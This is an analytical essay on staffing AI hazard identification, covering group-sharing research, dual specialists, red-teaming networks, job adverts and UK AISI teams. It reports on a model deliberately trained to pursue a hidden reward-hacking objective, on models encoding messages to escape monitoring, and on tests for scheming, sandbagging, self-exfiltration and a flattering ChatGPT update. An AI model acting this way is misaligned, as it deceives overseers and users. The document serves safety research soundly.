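Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, pooled 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Groups tended to share more information when their discussion was structured and when their task had a demonstrably correct answer. The average correlations, corrected for unreliable measurement, were 0.41 and 0.45. The structure could be as simple as a format that made every member contribute, which is some support for the guidewords and fixed rounds that engineers use in hazard meetings. It is harder to give a team reviewing an AI model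 a task with a correct answer. People who know that a puzzle has a solution have a reason to keep asking one another for clues, but the reviewers can't be sure there is anything left to find.

### What knowing two fields adds

In all of these experiments, participants receive the relevant facts. In practice, a specialist has to notice something before sharing it, and a dual specialist might notice what two colleagues would each overlook. Nielsen's 1992 usability study comes closest to measuring this.

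He asked 64 people to inspect a printed dialogue between a bank's automated telephone system and a customer trying to move $1,000 between accounts. The customer keys in the account numbers and the amount in cents, confirms the transfer, and only then learns that they do not have access to this function. The final list contained 16 faults. The inspectors were 31 computer science students with no training in usability, 19 usability specialists, and 14 dual specialists who also knew telephone systems.

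On average, a student found 22% of the problems, an ordinary specialist 41% and a dual specialist 60%. Both gaps were statistically significant. They were also very uneven across the problems. Nielsen picked out five on which the dual specialists led the ordinary specialists by at least 30 percentage points, and averaging his figures separately for these and the rest gives the following picture:

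| Average share found by one inspector | Students | Usability specialists | Dual specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 problems | 22% | 41% | 60% |
| The five with the largest gaps | 12% | 32% | 73% |
| The other eleven | 26% | 45% | 54% |

The five problems account for about two-thirds of the dual specialists' lead. Selecting problems by the size of the gap is bound to exaggerate the contrast, but Nielsen gives a plausible reason for each gap. In one problem, the system reads out the number of each menu option before describing it. This order is harmless on a screen and may even look tidier, but a caller has to remember the number before knowing whether they want that option. Only 11% of the ordinary specialists noticed this problem, compared with 71% of the dual specialists.

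This resembles a boundary hazard. Every usability specialist knew the general principle that a system should not burden its users' memory, but most lacked experience of how the principle applies differently over the telephone. Nielsen concludes that the dual specialists did better because they had this experience, and that they were not necessarily better usability specialists in general.

Adding inspectors can partly make up for less expertise. Nielsen pooled the lists of randomly selected inspectors and counted a problem as found if anyone in the pool had listed it. Three ordinary specialists found 74% of the problems and five found 87%, slightly more than the 81% found by two dual specialists. Three dual specialists found 90%. It took 14 students to pass 75%. Ordinary specialists found an average of 41% individually, from which the formula for equally difficult problems predicts 79% for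 a pool of three. The actual result was lower, as one would expect when some problems are much harder to find than others.

Pooling worked because some ordinary specialists found even the most obscure telephone problem. Each had an 11% chance of finding it, so the chance that at least one of ten would find it was about 69%.

The study has several limitations as evidence about hiring. The inspectors differed in more than their expertise, because nobody can randomly assign a career. Nielsen also added six of the 16 problems, including three of the five telephone problems, after reading the inspectors' lists, so people with telephone experience may have helped to define the test on which they excelled. An obscure fault that no one reported would not appear in the figures.

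Nielsen tested no telephone engineers without usability training, and no pairs of engineers and usability specialists working together. His results show that knowing two fields is better than knowing one, but they leave out the most important comparison, between one person who knows both fields and two colleagues who talk to each other. A company with a limited budget has to choose between those two options.

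The study replicated Nielsen's earlier finding that pooling several inspectors' lists helps a great deal. In four experiments reported in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990), single inspectors had found only between 20% and 51% of the problems. The evidence for the advantage of dual specialists is much weaker, because it comes from one short dialogue. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin found no clear benefit from assigning perspectives to software inspectors, but this is not a failed replication, because telling someone to read as a tester would does not give them a tester's experience. If anything, the two results support the same conclusion, that people need to know the second field and that telling them to imagine that knowledge is a poor substitute.

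### How much one virologist knows

Nielsen's specialists differed in whether they knew about telephones. Fields such as biosecurity have many more internal divisions, so a hiring plan that treats "a biologist" as a single kind of expert may be seriously misleading.

Götting, Medeiros and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its 322 questions cover laboratory work, mostly how to troubleshoot failed experiments when textbooks don't help. Virologists with internet access answered questions that other virologists had written, in sets tailored to their own specialities, and scored 22.1% on average. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions chosen for them.

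The experts' 22% score understates their knowledge of their own field because of how the test is marked. Each question offers several statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all of the correct ones and none of the others. If a question has six statements and someone judges each correctly 78% of the time, independently of the rest, they would get the whole question right with probability 0.78⁶, or about 0.22. Someone who was right about 87% of the statements would score about 0.43. On these illustrative assumptions, the model's doubled score reflects a moderate advantage on each individual judgement.

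The result is still a problem for anyone who plans to have one virologist check a model's answers. If specialists often disagree with the answer key on questions within their own speciality, a single reviewer will sometimes approve a wrong answer or reject a right one. Some of those disagreements may reflect real disputes between laboratories rather than ignorance, and a company would need several reviewers to tell the difference. The test did not compare virologists' scores inside and outside their specialities, so it does not show how much less they know outside them.

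*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places the model Beam among the highest-performing models on the virology test. The evaluation used a version with 279 questions but left out the 172 that require images, so its result is not comparable with the virologists' average on the full test. The report also covers the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory work on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reports that a score of 31% on this test exceeds that of the median expert biologist, again on questions tailored to each person's area.

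Despite these results, specialists are still needed to identify hazards. The tests measure whether a person or a model can solve a laboratory problem, but a biosecurity specialist also has to judge how much the solution would help an attacker. Someone who cannot solve a problem unaided may still see at once that a model's answer is dangerous. However, when models outscore most experts on the technical part, an expert may be less able to verify an alarming answer, and what looks like a harmless mistake in it may be correct.

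### Four teams and a hidden objective

Machine-learning specialists face a different difficulty, because a model may have an aim that does not show in ordinary use. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately created such a case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers commonly train a language model using a reward model, a second system that scores its answers as a stand-in for human judgement. The researchers taught a language model about a set of supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it had been taught about but not trained to exploit. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, regardless of what the user wanted.

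Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the model had acquired it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

The successful teams searched the training data for suspicious material and tried to provoke revealing behaviour in conversation. They also used sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can often label. A component that responds to discussion of reward models' flaws may help an investigator find the relevant training documents.

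The experiment is better evidence that access matters than that any one tool does. The three successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so comparing the teams cannot separate the benefit of interpretability from that of reading the data. Four teams and one model are also too few to give a reliable success rate.

It also provides little evidence about mixed teams, because the unsuccessful team differed from the others in its access, and all four were looking for a problem within machine learning. But if a company gives outside specialists only a chat window, they may miss a problem they could have found with the training data, and the company might then conclude that no problem existed.

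Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) later used the same model to test automated investigators. An AI agent identified the hidden objective in 13% of its investigations, and in 42% of cases when another agent combined the findings of many separate runs, much as Nielsen pooled lists.

### From student groups to AI hazards

*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* found that groups chose the worse option most of the time even when participants were paid for good decisions and given the same preferences, so that nobody had a reason to withhold information. The payment addressed an objection to hidden-profile research, that students choosing an imaginary president have no reason to try hard.

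Seniority doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, by Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons, studied senior business executives who looked up information about job candidates instead of receiving prepared sheets. Their groups, too, more often mentioned facts that everyone had found than facts that only one person had found. The process behind this seemed to differ from that in student groups, so remedies that work on students may not work as well on executives.

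The choice of task is a more serious limitation. Researchers build a hidden profile so that the facts everyone knows point towards the wrong answer. Most meetings are not set up this way, so an 18% success rate would be far too low a forecast for them. Members drawing up a hazard list also need not agree on a single winner, as they would in an election. If the biosecurity specialist mentions a danger that no one else understands, the secretary can still record it.

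The resemblance is much closer when the team decides which hazards to act on. In the earlier example of the laboratory's AI agent, everyone at the meeting may know that the model refuses dangerous requests and that the laboratory has had no incidents. But only the security specialist knows how easily an intruder could take over the agent, and only the biosecurity specialist knows what the equipment could make. The reassuring facts are shared while the alarming ones are divided among specialists, and Stasser and Titus's students failed when their information was distributed in the same way.

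Specialists, unlike students, may also struggle to judge the importance of what their teammates tell them. Any student can understand that a candidate is a poor listener, but a security engineer may not know whether a virologist's remark is alarming. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that teams of similar people shared more information than teams of dissimilar people. The correlation was modest (0.22) and came from only nine studies, but it suggests that the teams with the most to gain from sharing information do less of it.

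Familiarity may help groups share information that is split among their members. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale's *Group composition and decision making* found that, in a detective task, groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, while groups containing people who knew one another did best when the critical clues were scattered. The strangers tended to add up their individual opinions, while the acquaintances tended to pool their information. A company that brings in an outside specialist for one meeting may therefore get the specialist's opinion but not the facts its staff needed.

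Nielsen's findings apply less easily to AI hazards than the findings on groups do. His inspectors had the whole dialogue on paper, whereas an AI hazard may appear only after a particular prompt, with a particular tool, or over weeks of use. His three most serious problems were also easy to see, and more than half of the untrained students found each of them. There is no reason to expect the worst hazards of an AI model to be as easy to see. The pattern in the dual specialists' advantage should still carry over. Their advantage was large where one field changed the meaning of something in the other, and small elsewhere. A company would get the most from dual specialists by having them search the areas where the fields interact in this way, rather than giving them a share of the general workload.

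None of these experiments had domain experts and generalists red-team the same model, and none compared a dual specialist with a pair of single specialists. Building on the hidden-objective study, researchers could plant several known boundary hazards in a test system, give every team the same access and hours, and randomly assign single specialists to work alone or in pairs, with dual specialists as a further comparison. Recording what each person noticed before the pairs met would distinguish failing to recognise half of a hazard from failing to put the halves together, and would give the first direct estimate of c.

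## The record from AI companies: hiring, contracting and expert networks

Managers at an AI company, like researchers running an experiment, decide who takes part, what they can see and what they look for. These decisions largely determine which hazards anyone can notice. Managers can hire specialists, contract them individually, keep a network of them on call, engage a testing organisation, or offer a bounty to outsiders who get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI has used all five methods and has published a fair amount about how they work.

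### From GPT-4's testers to a network on call

OpenAI first asked outside experts to red-team a model in early 2022, while preparing the image generator DALL·E 2. For GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the possibility that the model would act autonomously or seek power (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*). For a later image generator, DALL·E 3, it was more interested in people who knew about misinformation and bias.

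GPT-4's testers discovered that the model could encrypt and decrypt text in formats such as Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. This ability matters little on its own, since free software does the same. But OpenAI then studied whether one model could encrypt or compress a message for another model to decrypt, which would matter a great deal if people supervised AI systems by reading their messages. Recognising that hazard takes some knowledge of both codes and how AI systems might escape oversight, so it looks like a boundary hazard that red teaming helped to uncover. Ahmad and colleagues do not report who made the discovery or what field they worked in.

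In 2023, OpenAI set up its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of experts, so that it would not have to find new testers before each major release. The call for applications listed 26 fields, including biology, chemistry, cybersecurity, alignment, persuasion, sociology and child safety. Applicants needed no experience with AI. Members could commit as little as five to ten hours a year, and OpenAI would pay them for their time on projects, but the call did not include a rate. They would work under non-disclosure agreements, and some work could stay confidential indefinitely. OpenAI chose which members to contact for each project, so some might not hear about a new model.

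Five to ten hours is about one working day. A virologist could use that time to try some awkward requests, but would have little left to learn what the model's tools can do or to get to know the security testers. In the detective-task experiment, groups whose members knew one another were better at pooling scattered clues, so this lack of contact could weaken the testing. OpenAI did offer members the chance to discuss red-teaming practices and findings with one another outside its projects. If they did so, the discussions might have raised c, the chance that people put together what each has noticed.

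### The company draws up the first list

Ahmad and colleagues also describe how OpenAI assembles a red team. Staff begin with "threat modelling", which here means finding, analysing and ranking risks. They consider early test results, abilities they expect to have improved, past problems with content policy, and likely uses of the product. Ideally, they write a hypothesis for each area about what might go wrong, who would suffer and who or what would cause it. They then pick testers to suit those areas, decide which versions of the model to give them, and provide an interface, instructions and a reporting format. Afterwards, they sort the findings and turn some into automated tests.

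Staff therefore choose the areas before they choose the people. In *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), OpenAI says that internal teams set the initial priorities and that outside testers later refine or expand them. This order makes sense because the staff have seen the early results and know how they built the model. However, if nobody inside the company knows a field, its hazards may never get onto the list, and then the company has no reason to invite anyone who does know it. For example, if no one on the staff studies how offices work, they may not think of the hazard that workers stop checking a usually reliable model, so they will not look for the organisational psychologist who would have raised it.

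Ahmad and colleagues reply that outsiders can broaden the areas of testing through what they know or what they find. Some evidence supports this. People testing GPT-4o's speech feature found the model unintentionally imitating the user's voice, and OpenAI then built safeguards and tests to detect it. Open-ended testing of DALL·E 3 exposed gaps in how it handled misleading, sexual and self-harm images. When OpenAI wants to explore new risks, it often gives testers open-ended instructions. It also has a broad list of possible testing areas, including medicine, law, elections and privacy, with questions it wants testers to help shape. One question is where the model's limitations in science could be dangerous if people relied on it in high-stakes work, so the list does not entirely omit over-reliance.

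This answers only part of the objection. In the voice and image examples, testers found new problems in a product that OpenAI had asked them to examine, but there is no sign that they led OpenAI to bring in a field it had left out. A chemist testing for one kind of weapon may well notice a problem with another, but is much less likely to notice that office staff trust the model too much. OpenAI could reduce this problem cheaply by asking for ideas before it sets priorities. An hour from one person in each of the network's 26 fields would be 26 hours of paid time.

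OpenAI's staff also decide which findings break an existing policy and, where no policy applies, whether to write a new one or change how the model should behave. A boundary hazard may be particularly likely to fall outside existing policies if the company wrote them one type of harm at a time.

OpenAI wants to automate as much red teaming as it can because the work takes a lot of time and money. For DALL·E 3, staff had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the ones testers had written. The company can rerun such tests cheaply on later models, but they mostly repeat the original testers' concerns, so even thousands of variations will not make up for the lack of a social scientist if none took part.

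### Expert probing and independent testing

By November 2025, OpenAI was distinguishing between several activities that are often all called red teaming. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "red teaming" for stress tests of specific safeguards and "subject-matter expert probing" for work in which specialists try the model on realistic tasks from their field and answer surveys about what it can do. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of experts received a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, and created their own end-to-end biological scenarios. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

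The experts chose the scenarios, but OpenAI had already chosen the field and decided to test how far the model could bring a motivated novice towards competence. Probing suits that purpose better than attacking safeguards, because refusals no longer hide what information the model can provide. But experts have to guess what a novice would find hard, and they may have forgotten. A human uplift study directly measures how much the model helps novices, so expert scores are best treated as a supplement to one.

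OpenAI also commissions independent evaluations, in which outside organisations apply their own methods. For GPT-5, these covered long autonomous tasks, scheming, evading oversight, planning laboratory experiments and offensive cybersecurity. Testing organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have published reports on OpenAI's models. Groups assessing biological and cyber risks tested the models with and without safeguards. Several others could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, to look for signs of deliberate underperformance. These testers had far more access than the unsuccessful team in the hidden-objective experiment.

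Sometimes outsiders review a company's method instead of running their own tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI trained it to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas such as biology and cybersecurity, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment to repeat this, so outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results. OpenAI changed its procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had not adopted the others.

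OpenAI offers to pay all of its third-party assessors, in money or free use of its models, although some decline. Payment never depends on the result. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their work for confidentiality and accuracy before they publish it. The contract excerpts it has released allow assessors to use their results for non-commercial research but require written approval before publication. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the assessors' own work.

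A company could use its right of approval to suppress embarrassing results, but for boundary hazards the restriction on sharing may matter more. Under these terms, a cybersecurity firm that finds an AI agent easy to hijack cannot directly tell the biosecurity group testing the same model. Unless OpenAI arranges for them to share their results, only its own staff can see both findings. The value of c then depends almost entirely on those employees, however good the outside testers are.

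### Specialists on the payroll

In July 2026, Anthropic was advertising 32 jobs to prevent the misuse of its models for purposes ranging from financial scams to nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). A spokesperson said the job titles name the exact harm because this is necessary to recruit the right candidates.

One of the posts was *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026). The analyst reads real exchanges with the model and judges whether the user is doing harmless research or attempting something dangerous. Applicants need either a degree in a physics- or nuclear-related field or relevant professional experience. They also need experience enforcing rules on a large online platform, but expertise in nuclear security is only preferred. The person hired may well specialise in both nuclear science and content moderation, rather than in nuclear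 science and machine learning.

Anthropic published two similar job posts on July 10, *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) and *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026). Enforcement analysts deal mainly with how people use released products, so they will often encounter a hazard only after release. They can still help with the next model by reporting gaps in policy. The spokesperson told Axios that the company also regularly hires experts to stress-test its systems before a model is released.

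The post described in OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* gives one person considerable influence over what outsiders examine. The specialist shapes the test questions, identifies outside experts to work with, and runs the "bio bounty" programme, which rewards people for submitting ways to misuse a model in biology. For that programme, the specialist reviews applications, invites known experts and leads the final review of biological risk before OpenAI makes an award. OpenAI asks for at least eight years of technical CBRN experience, which makes good judgement more likely, but one person's blind spots could still affect the questions, the choice of experts and the verdict on their findings.

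Google DeepMind tends to ask for more academic training. Its *Chemist (FTC - 12 Month Fixed Term Contract)* calls for a doctorate in synthetic organic chemistry and at least two years of further research or equivalent experience. The chemist designs tests of whether a model could help someone make or use chemical weapons, then briefs the executives who decide on its release. *Nuclear Engineer (2 year Fixed Term Contract)*, also from Google DeepMind, covers similar work on radiological and nuclear safety. Fixed terms give the company flexibility, but since models change every few months, a chemist who has learned how they fail and whom to ask about it may leave just as that knowledge becomes useful.

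In October 2026, the company was also looking for a nuclear expert with a doctorate in a field such as plasma physics, or equivalent experience, who had worked with a US government laboratory. Wilkins (2026), in *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists*, quotes an unusual requirement that the expert test models in a "demonstrably unclassified and non-export controlled manner". Google prefers candidates who can do so by developing "proxies", meaning tests of related science that is safe to discuss openly. A physicist may know which step in building a weapon is hardest but not be allowed to write a question about it. Someone with access to classified information would have to check whether a good score on the proxy means that the model could help build a weapon.

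A few job adverts are much broader in scope. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* covers every area of misuse as well as loss of control, and Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)* focuses on the effects of advanced models on society.

| Post | Hazards covered | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, chemist | Chemical weapons | $166,000–$244,000 |
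| Google DeepMind, nuclear expert | Nuclear weapons | $174,000–$252,000 |
| OpenAI, biosafety red teamer | Biological, with some other CBRN | $158,400–$320,000 |
| Anthropic, enforcement analyst | Radiological and nuclear | $245,000–$285,000 |
| Anthropic, enforcement analyst | Cyber | $285,000–$330,000 |
| OpenAI, threat modeller | All misuse areas and loss of control | $325,000 |
| Anthropic, emerging-risks scientist | Effects on society | $320,000–$850,000 |

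Google and OpenAI add bonuses or equity to these salaries. Axios also found OpenAI offering $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher in biological and chemical risks, so a narrow specialist can earn more than the table shows.

Where specialists work within a company may matter as much as how many there are. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes Google's plan to transfer an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people to the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026) reports that the team assesses risks from Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Some inside the company feared that the team would lose independence and become less able to identify risks in new models. Faverge's suggestion about management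 levels gives another reason for concern, because the nearest manager the team shares with the engineers who build the models will be higher up after the move.

### What each route buys

OpenAI's documents contain few prices or timings, so some of the entries below, especially on speed, are inferences from how each arrangement works.

| Route | Cost | Speed | Depth | Confidentiality | Who chooses the questions |
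|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | A full salary, often above $200,000 | Slow to recruit, then always available | Can follow a model throughout its development | Can discuss findings with colleagues | Staff and their managers |
| Individual contractors | A fee for each project | Fairly quick if the company knows whom to ask | Deep in one field, but brief | Non-disclosure agreement | The company sets the topic; experts may write the scenarios |
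| Standing network | Pay only for time on projects | Quick, since members have already applied | As little as five hours a year | Non-disclosure agreement, sometimes indefinite | The company picks the project and the members |
| Testing organisations | A fee or free use of models; some decline payment | Weeks for a review of methods | Own tests, sometimes with special access | The company approves publications | The company agrees the area; the testers design the tests |
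| Bounties | Awards, plus staff time to judge entries | Depends on who enters | Many attempts at a narrow problem | The company can screen applicants | The company sets the challenge |

The midpoint of Anthropic's pay range for the nuclear analyst is $265,000. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, the same money would buy ten hours from each of 88 outside experts. This would cover more fields very cheaply, but each expert would spend some of those hours learning to use the system, and hardly any would hear what the others had found.

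Bounties are the least suited to open-ended searches for hazards. OpenAI's biosafety specialist manages a set of challenge questions, and participants have good reason to concentrate on whatever wins an award. This tests efficiently whether a known safeguard works, but a participant who notices another hazard may have no incentive to report it unless the rules reward that too.

For hazards that span several fields, companies have more to gain from combining hiring, contracting and expert networks than from finding the best of the three. Outside experts can supply knowledge that staff lack, but usually only staff can see everyone's findings.

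### Who covers the ground between two posts

Job titles such as "Cyber Harm" and "Radiological & Nuclear Harms" suggest that nobody is responsible for hazards that fall between these fields. Anthropic tells its cyber analyst to escalate novel or ambiguous cases to "appropriate stakeholders", but this helps only if the analyst realises that a case is unusual and knows whom to tell. The security side of the hijacked laboratory agent case, for example, might look entirely routine.

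But Anthropic chooses narrow titles partly to attract the right applicants, so the titles may make jobs sound narrower than they are. *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Bio Harms* covers biological "and related CBRNE harms", where the E stands for explosives. *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)* is a post on an Anthropic team that handles CBRNE, cyber and other dangerous technologies together. Anthropic has also sought a red-team engineer to look for problems ranging from flaws in its technical infrastructure to new risks from advanced capabilities. At Google DeepMind, the chemist works with specialists in the other CBRN fields, and the engineer in its *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations* defends models against cyber, CBRNE and manipulation risks.

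OpenAI's threat modeller has the broadest remit. The role, which OpenAI calls a "central node", involves developing threat models for biological and cyber misuse, attack planning, loss of control and self-improving AI, and working closely with the company's Bio and Cyber Leads. If specialists rarely connect their findings, hiring one good coordinator could help more than hiring several more specialists.

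However, the threat modeller, as coordinator, has to hear about both parts of the hazard. OpenAI wants candidates for the role to have experience in threat modelling or risk analysis and a strong grasp of alignment research, but does not require training in biology. If the Cyber Lead treats the laboratory's insecure software as a routine repair job, the threat modeller may never learn of it.

Companies can therefore hire specialists in a single harm and still cover hazards that span fields, as long as those specialists work in joint teams. But these teams mostly combine neighbouring fields, such as chemical, biological and nuclear work, whose specialists already share a concern with weapons, dangerous materials and arms control. Hazards that span those fields and social science, or social science and machine learning, look much less well covered.

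Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar structure. It sets separate dangerous-capability thresholds for CBRN, cyber and manipulation, and treats a model's ability to do machine-learning research as a risk factor across several pathways. A model just below both the CBRN and cyber thresholds could still be dangerous in a laboratory where an intruder needs some of both capabilities.

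Of the adverts, the chemist's comes closest to identifying a particular boundary. The job includes updating Google's list of harms to cover risks from combining general AI models with specialist ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Someone at the company evidently noticed the combination and made it part of at least one person's job.

### How interpretability and social science come in

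Interpretability researchers need deeper access to a model than red teamers usually get. Ahmad and colleagues treat interpretability research as a separate form of risk assessment that may require such access. OpenAI gave outside testers more evidence by letting them read a model's chain of thought, but this was text the model had written and did not show them its internal workings.

Inside companies, shared research may link teams with different expertise. Anthropic tells applicants for an alignment post that they will often collaborate with its Interpretability team and its Frontier Red Team, which studies what advanced models can do. This connects the two teams indirectly, but it does not establish that interpretability researchers have a say before a release. Other specialists have a more direct role, according to Heaton's *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*. Internal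 leads and outside experts in fields including cybersecurity and biosecurity work with the engineers who build the evaluations required by Anthropic's safety policy.

Social scientists have a less certain role. OpenAI invited anthropologists, sociologists and political scientists to join its network, and it consults a council on well-being and a network of physicians about mental health. Such advisers can be influential, but a company may consult them too late or not at all. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, a problem such advisers might have recognised.

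The people who test for social harms often come from other fields. Google DeepMind's mitigations engineer deals with manipulation, but the company asks for experience with AI coding agents and machine-learning hardware. Anthropic's emerging-risks scientist works with the Societal Impacts team and helps shape decisions about products, safeguards and training, but Anthropic wants a fast experimentalist and does not require a background in social science. Google DeepMind does seek someone to study ethics and AI's effects on the world in its advert for *Research Scientist, Philosophy and Human Values, DeepMind*, but the role involves foundational research rather than model testing.

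### What outsiders can learn about the testers

Companies describe some of their testing in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. OpenAI's cards for GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1 describe red teaming, and those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 also cover the expert probing. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a developer might disclose which versions people tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and examples that influenced decisions. Their list omits the number of testers in each field and the hours they worked, and they don't give these figures for OpenAI's own red teams.

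Ten testers find about three times as many problems as one, on Nielsen and Landauer's average figures, but a statement that "external biosecurity experts tested the model" could describe a team of almost any size. A system card would be more informative if it gave the number of testers, their hours and their access for each field, and said whether people from different fields saw one another's findings. Companies have good reasons to keep some test questions and the names of some experts secret, but a count by field would reveal little.

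Figures for permanent staff are also hard to compare. Anthropic told Axios that it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety, while the figure of 90 for Google covers one team. Neither figure is broken down to show how many are biologists or social scientists.

Job adverts fill some of the gaps, but they are weak evidence. An advert shows that a company wanted someone for certain duties at a certain salary when it published the listing, but not that it hired anyone or that the person hired does the work described. A lack of adverts for political scientists might mean that a company has none, or that it already has all it wants. Adverts also reveal very little about authority. Google DeepMind promises that its chemist's evaluations will directly influence "Go/No-Go" decisions on releases, but outsiders cannot tell from this whether an executive would delay a model on a chemist's advice.

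## The record from government institutes: teams, pay, vetting and partners

Government institutes recruit from the same small pool of specialists as AI companies, with less money and more rules. But they can test unreleased models from several competing developers and clear some of their staff to work with state secrets. Britain employs many kinds of specialist in one institute. The United States has a small testing centre that relies on partners, while the EU has a regulator that draws on advisers and contractors.

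### AISI's teams

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It had about 200 staff in June 2026, according to its *Director AISI*, a job advert for one of its two leaders. DSIT (2026), the science and technology department that ran AISI at the time, reported that the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. The institute's *About* page lists its funding as £66 million a year, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October.

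| Team | What it studies | Expertise it seeks or uses |
|---|---|---|
| Chem Bio | Chemical and biological misuse | Machine learning, life sciences, chemistry, biosecurity, research software |
| Cyber and Autonomous Systems | Hacking, autonomous action, AI research by AI | Cybersecurity and software engineering |
| Red Team: Alignment | Deception, sabotage of research, models copying themselves out | Research engineers and scientists |
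| Red Team: Misuse | Ways around a model's safeguards | Research engineers and scientists |
| Red Team: Control | Failures in systems that monitor or restrain a model | Adversarial machine learning |
| Human Influence | Persuasion, flattery, whether a model admits to being an AI | Large experiments and studies of users |
| Societal Resilience | How society copes as critical sectors adopt AI | Studies of real-world use |

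The first five rows are based on *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*, *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* and *Expression of Interest- Red Team*. These are standing invitations rather than vacancies, so they are better evidence of whom AISI wants to hire than of whom it employs.

AISI's teams combine fields more than the companies' job titles do. Chem Bio seeks machine-learning researchers as well as biologists and chemists, and it explicitly invites people who have worked between AI and the natural sciences, who are likely to be specialists in both. In October 2026, according to the institute's *Blog*, it tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. Restricting who can use a risky biological tool does little good if an agent can recreate the tool from a paper. A mixed team seems better placed to notice this problem,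 because a programmer might see only a routine coding task and a biologist might trust the restriction.

Some hazards concern two teams. The Alignment sub-team looks for models that try to copy themselves out of a developer's systems, while the Cyber and Autonomous Systems team evaluates autonomy and hacking, the abilities such a model would need. Leveson calls this an overlap area, where shared duties bring both benefits and risks. The Red Team's three sub-teams say they share tools and findings and that many of their most influential projects draw on all three. All three work on machine learning and security, though, so this is cooperation between closely related fields.

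The hijacked laboratory agent would fall between Chem Bio and the cyber team, but AISI has a manager fairly close to both. The advert for a *Chief Research Officer* makes that person accountable for the institute's technical vision and for choosing which areas to focus on. The Director, an equal co-leader, runs policy, national security and operations. Candidates for the research post need a significant body of work in frontier AI, so the person who weighs a biological hazard against a social one will probably be a machine-learning researcher.

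The AI Security Institute's leadership has changed a lot. Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026, when the interim director returned to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). A month later, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that the chief technology officer, who had helped to build the research programme, would step back from full-time work. In the hidden-profile experiments, groups did better when members knew each other's areas of expertise. Long-serving leaders have much of that knowledge, and their successors need time to acquire it.

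### Pay, passports and vetting

AISI advertises salaries of £65,000 to £145,000 for specialists in the chemical and biological, cyber and red teams. At the top level, the base salary is £76,475 and a "technical allowance" makes up the rest. The employer pays a pension contribution of 28.97% on the base alone, which is worth about £22,000 a year at that level, compared with £42,000 if it covered the full salary. Specialists at the middle level earn £105,000 to £115,000, more than the £100,000 at which the Director's pay range starts.

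Even so, AISI's highest specialist salary is about $190,000, assuming an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, while Anthropic's enforcement posts start at $245,000. AISI has other attractions, such as early access to several companies' models, freedom from product deadlines and influence over government policy. These probably appeal more to researchers who want to publish than to people who need a higher salary to pay a mortgage in London.

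According to its *Careers* page, AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, but non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service requirements. Everyone in Chem Bio also needs Developed Vetting, a high level of security clearance, for which applicants must have lived in the UK for at least five of the past ten years. The *Careers* page gives a stricter rule of thumb of ten years or more. For the Red Team, AISI normally has only a strong preference for people who are eligible for a lower-level check, which usually requires about two years' residence.

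A leading virologist who has just moved from Singapore to London could therefore have trouble joining the team that most needs virologists, while a machine-learning researcher who made the same move would have a much easier time.

Clearance helps with hazard identification. Cleared government staff may be able to compare a model's answer with classified information about weapons, which Google DeepMind's nuclear expert must avoid. But they may then be unable to explain their concern to a colleague in Human Influence or to the company that built the model. Secrecy can therefore lower c, the chance that people put their findings together, even among colleagues in one building.

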